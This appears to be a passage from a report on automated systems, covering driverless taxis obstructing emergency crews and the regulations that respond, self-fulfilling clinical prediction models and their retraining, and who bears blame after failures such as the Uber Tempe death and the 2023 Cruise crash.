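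Waymo trains first responders, and after the San Francisco blackout it said it had trained more than 25,000. This training can teach an officer how to take control of a stopped car, as the deputy in Dallas needed to do, but it cannot prevent the car from blocking the road. The training also shifts some of the work of handling the company's failures to public employees, whose time Waymo does not necessarily pay for.

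When a crew does not know how to move a car, or cannot safely reach it, someone has to call the company. Since July 2026, California has required companies to respond to calls from emergency officials within 30 seconds, according to California Insider's *New California DMV Rules Allow Autonomous Vehicles to Be Cited*. This should shorten the wait, but the person who answers still has to identify the right car and get it to move, which could take much longer when many cars stall at once.

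### Keeping cars away from the scene

Under the same California rules, emergency officials can send a company an electronic request to keep its driverless cars out of an area, and the fleet must leave or avoid it within two minutes. Keeping the cars away spares firefighters from having to phone the company about them. Sierra Daily News reports that a company whose cars break the restriction may have its permit restricted or suspended.

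These zones are promising because they do not require the car to interpret the scene. The software only has to compare the car's position with a boundary on a map, and one message covers the whole fleet. But someone must first draw the boundary, usually while the emergency is getting worse. A car at 25 mph can travel about 1.3 kilometres in two minutes, so cars will still reach some scenes before the zone takes effect. A fixed boundary also does not suit a traffic break, which moves down the freeway with the patrol car.

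Texas responded differently after driverless taxis blocked first responders there. EMS1's *Texas tightens robotaxi rules after emergency response incidents* (2026) reports that new state regulations strengthen oversight of fleets and require companies to obtain a licence and prepare emergency response plans. Crews can learn from a plan whom to call and how to disable the car. How much it helps will depend on whether crews have read it before they need it and whether the cars behave as it describes.

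The licence may matter more, because the state can withdraw it. California could remove Waymo's cars from its freeways within days of the November incidents by changing the company's permit, without first proving negligence in court. Texas had previously let driverless cars operate without a special permit, so its officials had no comparable power.

### Why cities have so little say

Cities pay for many of the crews that deal with stalled cars, but states usually decide whether and where the cars may operate. A 2017 Texas law bars cities from regulating automated vehicles. In California, the DMV and the Public Utilities Commission issue the permits. San Francisco can ask these agencies to impose conditions, as its transportation agency did after the blackout, but it cannot itself limit the size of Waymo's fleet.

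California's new rules let local officials close an area during an emergency, and police can now cite companies for their cars' traffic violations. But neither power lets a city require a company to employ more roadside staff or prove that its cars can recognise a hose. Maxwell reports that Los Angeles officials are backing legislation to penalise driverless taxis that block traffic or emergency crews. In Arizona, a bill that would have made companies report near-misses to regulators failed. Those reports would have helped show how often crews have to intervene.

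States have a reasonable argument for keeping control of the rules for driverless cars. Los Angeles County alone contains 88 cities, and a taxi might cross several in one trip. If each city had its own rules, companies would struggle to comply, and crews from neighbouring cities might expect different things of the same car. But a single set of state rules could still require companies to pay for the time crews spend on their cars. Many US cities already charge building owners for repeated false fire alarms, which gives owners a reason to repair the alarm.

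## Predictions that change what they predict

Drivers respond to traffic forecasts as well as to traffic. If a navigation app predicts that a side street will be clear and sends a thousand drivers down it, the street fills up and the prediction fails. A prediction can also help cause the outcome it predicts. If doctors expect a patient to die, they may stop treating her, and she then dies even if treatment would have saved her.

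*When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) contrasts two medical predictions that can change their own outcomes. If a model predicts that a patient will soon return to hospital, staff may arrange extra help that keeps the patient at home. If a model predicts that a patient will die, doctors may switch to comfort care, which can itself lead to death. The second prediction is self-fulfilling, meaning that its use changes decisions in a way that makes the predicted outcome more likely. *The self-fulfilling prophecy in medicine* (Mertens, 2024) gives four conditions for a self-fulfilling prediction: people find it credible, they use it, the outcome depends on that use, and the predicted outcome occurs.

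Using a prediction to decide treatment is an intervention, much like introducing a new drug. Developers usually test a model on data from past patients, whose doctors chose treatments without it. A good result means that the model predicts well under those old decisions, but a hospital can't tell from it whether the new decisions will be better.

### A model that withholds radiotherapy

van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025), in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, describe a hypothetical medical centre that gives radiotherapy to all its patients with end-stage cancer. Because the treatment has side effects, experts advise the centre to use less of it. The centre decides to reserve it for the patients likely to live longest, and builds a model that predicts six-month survival from the growth rate of the tumour.

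Patients with fast-growing tumours die sooner, so the model gives them lower scores and the centre stops giving them radiotherapy. But these tumours also respond better to radiotherapy, so the patients who lose the treatment are the ones it was helping. The example uses invented survival figures and assumes that radiotherapy makes no difference to survival for patients with slow-growing tumours.

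| | Patients | Survivors when everyone is treated | Survivors when the model decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow tumours | 100 | 70 | 70 |
| Fast tumours | 100 | 40 | 25 |
| Total | 200 | 110 (55%) | 95 (47.5%) |

The model costs 15 lives, and its AUROC goes up. When a score takes only two values, AUROC is the average of sensitivity and specificity. Here sensitivity is the share of survivors who had slow tumours, and specificity is the share of those who died who had fast ones. Before the centre used the model, AUROC was

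(70/110 + 60/90) / 2 ≈ 0.65,

and afterwards it is

(70/95 + 75/105) / 2 ≈ 0.73.

A manager who monitored only AUROC would think the model had improved. The model separates survivors from non-survivors better because patients with low scores no longer get the treatment that kept some of them alive.

Doctors use predictions in this way. Van Amsterdam and colleagues give the example of the Manchester score for small cell lung cancer, which is meant to spare patients with a poor outlook from futile treatment. They do not cite it as a case of harm. Whether such a rule does harm depends on whether the treatment would have been futile.

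### What a change in AUROC means

To generalise the example, van Amsterdam and colleagues use three definitions:

- A threshold policy treats a patient only if the model's prediction is above a set value.
- A model is self-fulfilling at that threshold if its AUROC after deployment is at least as high as before.
- A model is harmful to a group if the group's outcomes are worse under the new policy than under the old one.

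The analysis assumes that the model uses a single feature with two values, such as slow and fast growth. It also assumes that doctors treated either everyone or no one before deployment and treat only one of the two groups afterwards, while the mix of patients stays the same.

Under these assumptions, only one group's treatment changes. AUROC rises if that group's outcomes move further from the other group's, and falls if they move closer. Whether the rise or fall is desirable depends on which group's treatment changed, which gives eight cases.

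| Who gets treatment under the model | Earlier practice | If AUROC rises | If AUROC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with a good predicted outcome | Treat everyone | Harmful | Beneficial |
| Patients with a good predicted outcome | Treat no one | Beneficial | Harmful |
| Patients at high risk of a bad outcome | Treat everyone | Beneficial | Harmful |
| Patients at high risk of a bad outcome | Treat no one | Harmful | Beneficial |

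The radiotherapy model belongs in the top row. Patients with slow-growing tumours kept their treatment, so AUROC could rise only if patients with fast-growing tumours did worse.

If a treatment helps every group, a model that reserves it for patients with a good outlook will always be self-fulfilling. The model is harmful if it takes the treatment away from a group that was benefiting. Both results hold however accurate the model was on past patients, so a high test score does not rule out harm. Van Amsterdam and colleagues also found harmful models in numerical experiments without extreme treatment effects. Some harmful deployments raised AUROC by more than 0.1.

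Few hospitals could apply the table directly, because doctors seldom treat everyone or no one, most models use many features, and a shift in the mix of patients can by itself change AUROC. van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend the table only for judging, after the fact, whether a model deployed without proper testing may have done harm. Their warning about AUROC is more robust than the table, because a single counterexample is enough to show that a rising AUROC does not guarantee a benefit.

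### What calibration can reveal

A model is well calibrated if its predicted risks match actual outcomes, so that 40% of patients given a 40% chance of survival survive. On past patients, the radiotherapy model correctly predicted 70% survival for slow tumours and 40% for fast ones. Once the centre uses it, only 25% of patients with fast tumours survive. Checking calibration would therefore reveal a problem that AUROC doesn't show, although an influx of sicker patients could produce the same gap.

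Good calibration after deployment is not necessarily reassuring either. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that a model calibrated on past data stays calibrated after deployment only if, for each group, either treatment did not change or the change had no effect on the outcome. They conclude that a model that stays calibrated in this way is useless for treatment decisions.

That is slightly too strong, because the proof covers only the outcome the model predicts. If the centre had instead used the same predictions to withdraw radiotherapy from patients with slow tumours, survival would have stayed at 70% and 40%, the model would have remained calibrated, and 100 patients would have avoided the side effects.

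### Warnings that prevent the outcome

A useful model can also appear to fail, and researchers call such a model a victim of its own success. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of software that predicts dangerously low blood pressure in patients with sepsis. Staff respond to a warning with fluids and hydrocortisone, and the patient's blood pressure holds, so the records show a false alarm.

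Suppose a ward has 1,000 patients. Without warnings, 50 of the 100 patients at high risk and 45 of the other 900 go into shock. The hospital then starts using a model that identifies the high-risk group, and early treatment reduces the cases of shock in this group from 50 to 10. The total falls from 95 to 55, but the model's positive predictive value drops from 50% to 10%, and its AUROC from 0.74 to 0.54. If the hospital switched the model off because of these lower scores, 40 more patients would go into shock.

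Some disappointing results do reflect a flawed model. The first Epic sepsis model did badly partly because it had learned to follow doctors' suspicions. To distinguish a model that is working from one that is deteriorating, Balcarcel and colleagues suggest measuring how consistently clinicians follow its recommendations. If staff act on most warnings and fewer patients go into shock, the apparent false alarms may be cases where a warning prevented shock. If staff ignore the warnings, the model cannot have prevented those cases.

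### Retraining on altered outcomes

When a model's performance falls, the usual advice is to retrain it on recent data. On the ward above, recent data show that high-risk patients have only a 10% chance of shock, because they now get early treatment. If the hospital sends warnings at a predicted risk of 20% or more, the retrained model will no longer trigger warnings for these patients, and half of them will once again go into shock. Later retrainings will alternately restore and remove the warnings.

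*Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias* (Liley, Emerson and colleagues, 2020) uses the term "naive updating" for retraining a model on outcomes that its earlier predictions influenced, without accounting for that influence. The paper compares this to deciding that a country no longer needs flu vaccines because few people catch flu, when widespread vaccination is the reason so few do. Similarly, if doctors take patients off a dangerous drug because of their risk scores, a model retrained on those patients' outcomes will underestimate the drug's danger.

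Liley and colleagues prove that repeated updating can make scores swing between two values indefinitely. In other cases the scores settle down, but that can be bad for patients too. Suppose that a group has a 50% risk without treatment and that doctors work harder for patients with higher scores, so that

risk after treatment = 0.5 − 0.4 × score.

The original model gives these patients a score of 50%, and treatment brings their risk down to 30%. A retrained model gives them 30%, so doctors do less and the risk rises to 38%. After further updates, the score and the risk converge at about 36%. The model is then perfectly calibrated, but the patients were safer with the original score. If doctors responded more strongly, so that each extra ten points of score cut the risk by more than ten points, the score and the risk would keep swinging up and down with each update.

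Retraining can also entrench a self-fulfilling prediction. Balcarcel and colleagues imagine a model that predicts 9% survival for patients with severe lung failure who have had a stem-cell transplant. Their hospital refuses to put anyone with a predicted survival below 10% on a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body. These patients die without it, and the next version of the model, retrained on their deaths, predicts 0%. If the machines improve enough to save some of these patients, the hospital will not find out.

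*Implications of the Use of Artificial Intelligence Predictive Models* (2023) estimated the size of such effects by simulating the use of models in 130,000 intensive care admissions at two US health systems. With sensitivity fixed at 90%, a model that predicted death lost between 9% and 39% of its specificity after one retraining. A model for predicting death that was developed after the hospital had begun using one for kidney injury lost 8% to 15% of its specificity. Successfully using one tool can therefore make another less specific. The records came from real patients, but the researchers had to assume how often clinicians would follow the models and how well treatment would work.

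### The general theory

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, built a mathematical theory for all predictions that influence their own outcomes. If θ stands for a model's parameters, D(θ) is the distribution of data that results when people use that model. Ordinary machine learning treats this distribution as fixed. Perdomo and colleagues instead judge a model by its performative risk, which is its average error on the data it helps to create:

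PR(θ) = the expected loss of model θ on data drawn from D(θ).

A model is performatively stable if retraining it on D(θ) produces the same model, as with the score that settled at 36%. A model is performatively optimal if no other model has a lower performative risk. Retraining converges on a stable model if small changes to the model change the data only modestly and the measure of error is smooth and strongly convex (roughly, bowl-shaped). Without these conditions, retraining may never converge.

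A stable model is not necessarily optimal, and neither a stable model nor an optimal one is necessarily good for the people it scores. Perdomo and colleagues point out that a bank may charge a high interest rate to a customer it considers risky, which makes the customer more likely to default. We can illustrate this with invented numbers by adapting their example of a biased coin. Suppose that some customers would default 70% of the time if the bank predicted 50%, and that each further ten percentage points of predicted risk adds two percentage points to the real risk.

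| Model | Predicted risk of default | Actual risk of default |
|---|---|---|
| Trained before predictions had any influence | 70% | 74% |
| Performatively stable | 75% | 75% |
| Performatively optimal | 83% | 77% |

The optimal model has the lowest squared error although it exaggerates the risk. It pushes more customers into default, which makes the outcome more certain and therefore easier to predict. A bank that chose its model purely for accuracy would choose the one that caused the most defaults.

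Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, later proved that social events can always be predicted accurately, no matter how the predictions influence them, though he adds that such predictions are often undesirable. *Evaluating and Correcting Performative Effects of Decision Support Systems* (2024) notes that the original theory compares models only with one another, not with using no model, so it cannot define the effect of introducing one. A hospital needs that comparison when deciding whether to buy a model.

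### Deaths after cardiac arrest

Few documented cases show a deployed clinical model doing harm through self-fulfilling predictions, and the radiotherapy and stem-cell examples are hypothetical. The scarcity of documented cases is weak evidence that such harm is rare, since a hospital that monitors only accuracy would be unlikely to notice it.

The best evidence concerns predictions that doctors make themselves. Many people whose hearts have stopped remain in a coma after resuscitation. If doctors expect no meaningful recovery, they and the family may decide to withdraw life support, and the patient dies. *Can we learn from hidden mistakes?* points out that if the prognosis was wrong, nobody can learn from the error. Mertens distinguishes predictions that change the outcome from those that change only how or when it happens, as when a patient who could not have survived dies sooner. Both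 look like correct prognoses in the hospital's records.

Elmer, Coppler and colleagues (2025), in *Recovery Potential in Patients After Cardiac Arrest*, asked 38 experts to review 1,431 deaths after cardiac arrest at one US centre. In 867 of these cases, staff had withdrawn life support because they expected a poor neurological outcome. The other 564 patients died of organ failure or another cardiac arrest, and staff may have limited their treatment. Three or four experts usually reviewed each case, and each independently estimated the patient's chance of waking up and leaving hospital alive if full treatment had continued.

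In 63.8% of cases, at least one expert put the chance at 1% or more. All the experts did so in only 15.9% of cases, and all put it at 10% or more in 18 cases. Most of these patients would probably have died anyway, but every death is recorded as proof that the outlook was hopeless. The experts knew that the patients had died, which may have made their estimates more pessimistic.

If developers train a model on these records and count every death as a failure to recover, the model largely learns when doctors tend to give up. If they leave out the uncertain cases, it learns from unusually fortunate patients. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (Shen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) covers 2,497 patients from the same centre. Of the 1,068 whose outcome was clear, 68% had recovered.

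Shen and colleagues trained one neural network on the clear cases alone and others on the experts' estimates as well.

| Training | AUROC, clear cases | Brier score, clear cases (lower is better) | Average gap from experts' estimates, uncertain cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear cases only | 0.882 | 0.116 | 41 percentage points |
| Moderate weight on experts | 0.883 | 0.230 | 12 percentage points |
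| Heavy weight on experts | 0.884 | 0.407 | 5 percentage points |

The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the actual outcome. The three networks are indistinguishable by AUROC, but the first gave the uncertain patients much higher chances of recovery than the experts did, while the last gave low chances even to many people who had recovered. No training method can recover the missing outcomes, and agreement with the experts doesn't show that a network is right, because the experts may share the pessimism that led doctors to withdraw treatment.

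Less pessimism may save lives in some conditions. Minhas, Sammut-Powell and colleagues (2021) report in *Are do-not-resuscitate orders associated with limitations of care beyond their intended purpose* that survival after brain haemorrhage improved markedly at an English centre when it introduced a standard package of early care. The improvement came through fewer do-not-resuscitate orders on the first day. The study was observational, so other changes at the centre may have contributed.

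### Testing the decisions

Van Amsterdam et al. and Balcarcel et al. both recommend cluster-randomised trials, in which hospitals, wards or clinicians are randomly assigned to use the model or not. Researchers then compare patients' outcomes rather than measuring the model's accuracy. If several cancer centres tested the radiotherapy model in such a trial, survival would be about 47.5% with the model and 55% without it. The trial would need roughly 700 patients in each arm for an 80% chance of detecting this difference, and more if patients at the same centre tend to have similar outcomes. Balcarcel et al. warn that these trials are expensive and can take years, by which time the model may be out of date.

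Developers can also build models that predict the outcome under each possible treatment. For a patient with a fast tumour, such a model would estimate 40% survival with radiotherapy and 25% without it, and for a slow tumour 70% either way. Doctors could then see whom the treatment helps. But the centre had always treated everyone, so its records contain no data on survival without radiotherapy. The developers would need data from a randomised trial, or from hospitals that treated only some patients. If they used the hospital data, they would have to assume that the records capture every important reason why doctors treated some patients and not others.

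Another approach is to give a model the earlier prediction as an input, so that it can learn the prediction's effect. *Actions Have Consequences* (2026) found that this could greatly improve accuracy, but warned against treating it as a complete solution because results depended heavily on how people used the deployed model.

*Holdouts set for safe predictive model updating* (2022) proposes that hospitals keep a group of patients for whom nobody calculates a score, and train each update to the model only on them. Patients who were scored but not treated are not an adequate substitute, because their doctors may have had good reasons not to treat them. If the group is too small, the new model will be inaccurate, and if it is too large, many patients will miss the benefit of the old one.

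Withholding a useful warning from patients is ethically uncomfortable. If warnings were withheld for a random tenth of the ward's 1,000 patients, about ten high-risk patients would miss early treatment, and five of them would go into shock instead of one. Naive retraining, which switched off the warnings for everybody, would cause 40 extra cases of shock.

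## Who answers for the harm

Suppose a hospital uses recent records to retrain its model for predicting shock. The model then stops giving warnings, and a patient goes into shock. The vendor recommended regular retraining, the hospital approved the update, the nurse relied on the absence of a warning, and a regulator allowed the vendor to sell the product. Each had some control over the outcome.

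| | What they control | How they may have to answer |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Target, training data, design, instructions | Recalls, product liability, contract claims |
| Deploying organisation | Purchase, local testing, staffing, thresholds | Negligence claims, loss of permits |
| Front-line worker | The decision about one patient or one moment on the road | Malpractice claims, dismissal, prosecution |
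| Regulator | Permits and required tests | Public inquiries, political pressure |

A driverless taxi company often develops and operates its own cars, which makes responsibility easier to trace than in a hospital. There, the software vendor can blame the way staff used the software, the hospital can blame the software, and both can blame the doctor or nurse who made the last decision.

### The moral crumple zone

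A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) uses the title phrase for a person who takes the blame when a complex system fails, despite having had limited control over it. Elish argues that this protects the technological system at the expense of its nearest human operator.

One of her examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. Maintenance workers trying to clear a clogged pipe accidentally cut off the flow of water. A relief valve then jammed open, and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level in the steam generator, so the operators relied on the level in a different tank, which stayed full. They concluded there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. More than a third of the uranium core melted.

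Newspapers blamed human error. Elish accepts that the operators made the accident worse but objects to judging their actions in isolation. Managers had known about the clogging for weeks and kept the reactor running, and the designers had built a control room that misled the operators.

Slate's *Why do blame humans when automation fails?* (2016) explains that US pilots remain legally responsible for a flight even while software controls the plane.

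Calling someone a moral crumple zone means claiming that they had little control and took too much of the blame. Heavy blame alone does not show this, since the person blamed most may also have had the best chance of preventing the accident.

### The prosecution after Tempe

Arizona prosecutors charged Rafaela Vasquez, the operator in the Uber test car that killed Elaine Herzberg, with negligent homicide. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser crime of endangerment and received three years of supervised probation, according to LAist's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment*.

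Uber faced no criminal charge. The local prosecutor's office had previously worked with the company, so it asked another county to decide. That county's attorney cleared Uber after what she called a very thorough review (Polk, 2019). The law firm Jones Day (2019) noted that her office gave no further explanation.

Vasquez therefore took all of the criminal blame, as we would expect from Elish's idea. The claim about control fits less well, because Vasquez could have kept her eyes on the road. But Uber had removed the second crew member and other safeguards, which left her to catch the software's errors alone. Her lawyer said a crash was bound to happen.

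Her lawyers also disputed what she was looking at. The police said she was streaming a television show. The defence said the show was playing on her personal phone on the passenger seat, and that she was reading a messaging program for Uber employees on her work phone. If so, she was looking away from the road to read her employer's messages.

The person prosecuted was partly to blame for the death, but the prosecution left out others who had helped cause it. The NTSB listed Arizona's weak oversight of testing as a contributing factor, and no official faced a penalty for it.

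Civil courts can divide responsibility between a driver and a manufacturer. In August 2025, a federal jury in Miami found the driver two thirds responsible and Tesla one third responsible for a fatal 2019 crash that involved Autopilot.

### The case for individual duty

Rachel Mitchell, whose office prosecuted Vasquez, said that safety must always be a driver's first priority, "regardless of whatever technology might be available", according to 93Q Country's *Backup Uber driver of self-driving car that killed pedestrian in 2018*. A practical argument for this view is that operators would have less reason to put their phones away if they knew that only their employer would answer for a crash. A company also cannot supervise every second of a shift, so it has to rely on operators who feel responsible.

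The threat of punishment can influence choices, such as whether to pick up a phone, but it can do little about the limits of attention that Bainbridge described, because nobody chooses to lose concentration. In a hospital, fear of blame may also make doctors override good advice more often.

Blaming only the operator also weakens the company's incentive to prevent crashes. A second crew member costs money on every trip, and the company has less reason to pay for one if the operator will take the blame for a crash. Individual duty is a good reason to hold an inattentive operator responsible, but not to excuse the company.

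### Doctors who follow or reject advice

Nayan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Users' Security, Privacy, and Trust Concerns in Healthcare AI Systems*, analysed 6,514 posts raising such concerns in medical communities on Reddit. Human oversight was the most common topic, at 31.6%, and some posters asked who is accountable when AI contributes to a clinical error.

US courts have decided few cases about clinical AI, so liability mostly has to be inferred from general malpractice law. A patient usually has to show that a doctor failed to provide reasonable care and that this failure caused an injury. The doctor's risk of liability depends on whether the AI's advice was right and whether the doctor followed it.

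| | Doctor follows the advice | Doctor rejects the advice |
|---|---|---|
| Advice was right | Usually no injury to sue over | Exposed if a competent doctor would have acted on it |
| Advice was wrong | Exposed if a competent doctor would have noticed the error | Usually no injury to sue over |

While an AI tool is new, a doctor who gives the usual treatment has a fairly strong defence, even if the tool recommended something better. If most doctors come to rely on the tool, ignoring it becomes harder to defend. The law may therefore discourage doctors from following unusual but correct advice at first, and later from rejecting mistaken advice.

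Software also records the warnings that staff ignore. Suppose a nurse dismisses 100 sepsis alerts, and four of those patients turn out to have sepsis. The family of one of the four can show a jury the alert the nurse dismissed, and the jury may never hear about the 96 false alarms. Only the nurse's name is recorded with the dismissal, even though the hospital chose the alert threshold that produced the false alarms.

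Her employer or its insurer will usually pay any damages, but she could still lose her job or her licence.

### The Cruise crash of October 2023

Cruise, the driverless taxi company that General Motors (GM) owned, had no operator to blame when one of its cars crashed in San Francisco on October 2, 2023. The fault in the technology is unusually easy to distinguish from the fault in the organisation in this case. Cruise (2024) published two investigations it had commissioned. The law firm Quinn Emanuel examined Cruise's dealings with regulators, and the engineering consultancy Exponent examined the car.

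At about 9:29 p.m., a woman crossed against a "Do Not Walk" signal and paused in the path of a human-driven Nissan. The Nissan hit her and threw her in front of a Cruise car in the next lane. The Nissan's driver fled.

| Seconds from the Cruise car's impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| −2.9 | The Nissan hit the woman at about 22 mph without braking |
| −0.8 | She landed in the Cruise car's lane |
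| −0.25 | The Cruise car's software began to brake and steer away |
| 0 | The Cruise car hit her at about 19 mph |
| 1.8 | The car stopped for less than a tenth of a second, then moved forward with her underneath |
| 5.8 | A mismatch in wheel rotation caused the software to order an immediate stop |
| 8.8 | The car came to rest, having dragged her about 20 feet |

Exponent concluded that the car may not have been able to avoid hitting her, and that a reasonable human driver probably could not have either. But an attentive driver would have known the car had hit something and would not have driven on without checking.

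The car moved because its software wrongly classified the collision as a side impact. It made this error because, just before the impact, the car's laser sensors could detect only her raised leg, which pointed towards the next lane. The software would have made an emergency stop after a frontal collision, but it was designed to pull over to the outermost lane after a side impact. The car was already in that lane, but its map mislabelled the lane's edge, so the software kept searching for an acceptable place to stop.

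Exponent identified no hardware failure or software fault that could have contributed to the incident. That is true only narrowly, because the map was wrong and the design allowed a car to drive off after losing track of a person it had just hit. The car was pulling out of traffic, which would have been sensible after a minor scrape. Cruise later recalled 950 automated driving systems and developed an update that would have kept the car still.

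### What Cruise told regulators

At 3:45 a.m. on October 3, a Cruise engineer posted on an internal channel that the car had moved after the collision. By morning, more than 100 employees knew that it had dragged the woman.

Early news reports had blamed Cruise's car and left out the Nissan, and senior staff were preoccupied with correcting them. One wrote that "we are under siege". The company showed reporters a video that ended just before its car hit the woman, and told them that the car had stopped immediately after the impact. Staff drafted that statement before they knew the car had dragged her, but Cruise continued to give journalists inaccurate information well into the afternoon.

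Cruise planned to show regulators a 45-second video that showed the dragging, and then answer questions. According to Quinn Emanuel, internet problems probably prevented officials from seeing it properly in three of that day's meetings. In each, Cruise's staff failed to mention the dragging. The video played properly only for San Francisco's transport, police and fire officials, who then asked about it.

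The DMV said it had not seen the car's second movement and learned of it from another agency. All but one of the Cruise participants interviewed said they had shown the DMV the full video, and a forensic check of the presenter's computer could not settle whether they had. The California Public Utilities Commission filed a sworn statement from an analyst whom Cruise had phoned that day (CPUC, 2023). The caller told her the car had stopped immediately and contacted remote assistance.

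NHTSA received the full video that afternoon, but Cruise's written reports were still wrong. The agency required an account of "pre-crash, crash, and post-crash details", and Cruise left the reports largely to a paralegal. His first report omitted the dragging. Before filing the second, he asked colleagues for any updates on the incident, and in particular on the woman's condition. One replied that there were none, meaning only her condition, but the paralegal took this as the answer to both questions and reported that nothing had changed. The remote helper who answered "No" about the school bus in Austin may have been asked a similar double question.

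The paralegal could easily have become the moral crumple zone, but Quinn Emanuel blamed senior lawyers and executives for giving him the task with little supervision. In its report, the firm also criticised poor leadership, a lack of coordination and an "us versus them" attitude towards regulators.

The law firm Quinn Emanuel found that the evidence did not establish that Cruise intended to mislead regulators. Smith (2024) pointed out that the firm's clients included Cruise and GM, and that its report omits GM's internal discussions. Ten months later, Cruise accepted responsibility for a criminal charge of giving NHTSA a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence its investigation (U.S. Attorney's Office, *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*). That is hard to reconcile with the firm's finding, although a company may accept such a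 charge to avoid a trial.

### What the crash cost Cruise

| Date | Consequence |
|---|---|
| October 24, 2023 | The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits |
| June 2024 | The state utilities commission fined it $112,500 |
| September 2024 | NHTSA imposed a $1.5 million penalty and two years of regular reporting |
| November 2024 | Federal prosecutors agreed to defer prosecution for three years, with a $500,000 fine |
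| December 2024 | GM stopped funding the taxi service |

The California DMV's *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023) lists among the grounds for suspension both that the cars were unsafe and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. A software update could fix the collision response but not the misrepresentation. The DMV wrote in its order that Cruise's omission also created a risk of its own, because it hindered the department from judging whether the cars were safe. For three weeks, Cruise kept operating driverless cars that could have responded to a similar collision in the same way.

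The utilities commission fined Cruise the maximum available, $7,500 for each of the 15 days that the company withheld information, according to Claims Journal (2024). SFist (2024) reports that the commission rejected calls for an independent investigation and that Cruise paid the injured woman $8 million.

The three fines total about $2.1 million. GM (2024) expected restructuring Cruise to save more than $1 billion a year, so the fines came to less than one day of those savings. Losing the permits did Cruise far more harm, because it could no longer carry passengers in driverless cars in its home market. GM said it decided to leave the taxi business because of the time and money required and growing competition. It did not mention the crash, so we cannot tell how much the crash contributed.

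### Commercial pressure, secrecy and contracts

On the morning after the crash, the director of the DMV was already due at Cruise's offices to discuss expanding the company's fleet. A company in that position has an obvious reason to emphasise the other driver's fault. It also holds nearly all the evidence, because its cars record the crash, and its staff decide which part of the video to show.

Regulators can demand more data, but often do so only after something has gone wrong. NHTSA's *Consent Order* required Cruise to report its mileage and number of cars by zip code, its software updates and its known traffic violations. Such data would help regulators judge any fleet. In June 2026, however, NHTSA withdrew a proposed voluntary programme of reporting and public disclosure for driverless car developers, saying that its newer initiatives served its aims better, according to Venable's *The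 On-Ramp* (2026). Companies still keep basic facts about their remote helpers private.

If a vendor keeps secret how its model works, a hospital buying the model has to test it on its own patients to learn how well it performs there. Testing takes time and data specialists, so a small hospital may rely on the vendor's figures instead. Those figures may not hold for its patients, as the differing results for Epic's sepsis model show.

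Contracts can make the problem worse by moving liability away from whoever could prevent the harm most cheaply. Suppose a fault in a model costs each of 50 hospitals an average of $10,000 a year in compensation, and the vendor could fix it once for $200,000. The fix would save the hospitals $500,000 a year. If the contracts make the hospitals pay all claims, the vendor gains little by fixing the fault. No single hospital would spend $200,000 to save $10,000 a year, even if it had access to the code. The hospitals could bargain together only if they knew they shared the problem, and confidentiality clauses may prevent them from finding out.

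Moving all liability to the vendor would not work either, since the vendor cannot control a hospital's staffing or stop it from ignoring instructions.

### Which harms the rules reach

The main rules at the end of 2026 divide responsibility differently, and some were not yet fully in force.

| Rules | Who mainly answers | What they reach | What they largely leave out |
|---|---|---|---|
| US medical device law | Manufacturer | Design and accuracy of software that counts as a device | Local staffing, alert fatigue, administrative predictions |
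| US vehicle recalls | Manufacturer | Dangerous behaviour by the car, including bad priorities | Staffing of remote assistance, costs to cities |
| California permits | Operating company | Unsafe operation, false information, conflict with emergency crews | Privately owned cars with driver assistance |
| UK Automated Vehicles Act 2024 | Authorised company and licensed operator | Driving behaviour, handovers, withheld safety information | Driver assistance, test cars with safety drivers |
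| EU AI Act, high-risk duties | Provider and deploying organisation | Data quality, human oversight, monitoring | Most duties for vehicles, harms outside the listed uses |

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software meant to diagnose or treat disease. A 2016 law exempts some decision-support software for health professionals. To qualify, the software must not analyse medical images, and the professional must be able to review the basis of each recommendation independently, among other conditions. In January 2026 the FDA issued guidance that relaxed its approach to software that offers a single recommendation when only one is clinically appropriate.

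The exemption assumes that a doctor who can check the advice will check it well enough. The experiments on automation bias give good reason to doubt this.

The same law excludes administrative software, including tools that use past insurance claims to predict future use of care and tools that determine eligibility for benefits. Device law therefore probably does not cover this report's clearest examples of badly chosen targets, which are the care-management algorithm that favoured White patients and insurers' predictions of nursing home stays. Patients have to rely on other laws, as in the contract claims against UnitedHealth.

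US car manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and NHTSA can order a recall if it finds a safety defect. Recalls can address software that follows a bad rule as designed, as with Cruise's pull-over and Waymo's school bus fault, but they can't easily address a company employing too few remote helpers. *Green Lights and Red Flags* (Fischer, 2026) reports that NHTSA opened a public docket in July 2026 on new guidance covering remote assistance, safety management and emergency crews. A bill in Congress would go further by setting binding rules on emergency hotlines and restricted areas, with civil penalties for companies that break them.

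State permits fill part of the gap. California used them against Cruise for misrepresentation and against Waymo for entering closed freeway lanes. Fischer also reports that the US transport secretary asked Congress for a voluntary pilot programme with power to override state laws. Depending on its wording, the programme could remove states' power over permits, which has changed companies' behaviour fastest. Venable says the planned federal rule on how well automated systems drive has not yet been formally proposed.

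The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 deals most directly with the moral crumple zone. Each authorised vehicle must have a named company that answers for how it drives. While the system is driving, the person in the driver's seat cannot be prosecuted for how the car drives, but must respond to a request to take over. If nobody is in that seat, a licensed operator is responsible for overseeing the trip. A company that withholds or falsifies safety information commits a crime, and the penalties are heavier if someone dies or is seriously injured. The government planned to have the full scheme working in the second half of 2027.

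This would have suited the Cruise case well but would not have protected Vasquez. The immunity covers only vehicles the government has authorised as self-driving, and hers was an experimental car that needed a safety driver. Drivers who use Level 2 systems also remain responsible for their cars.

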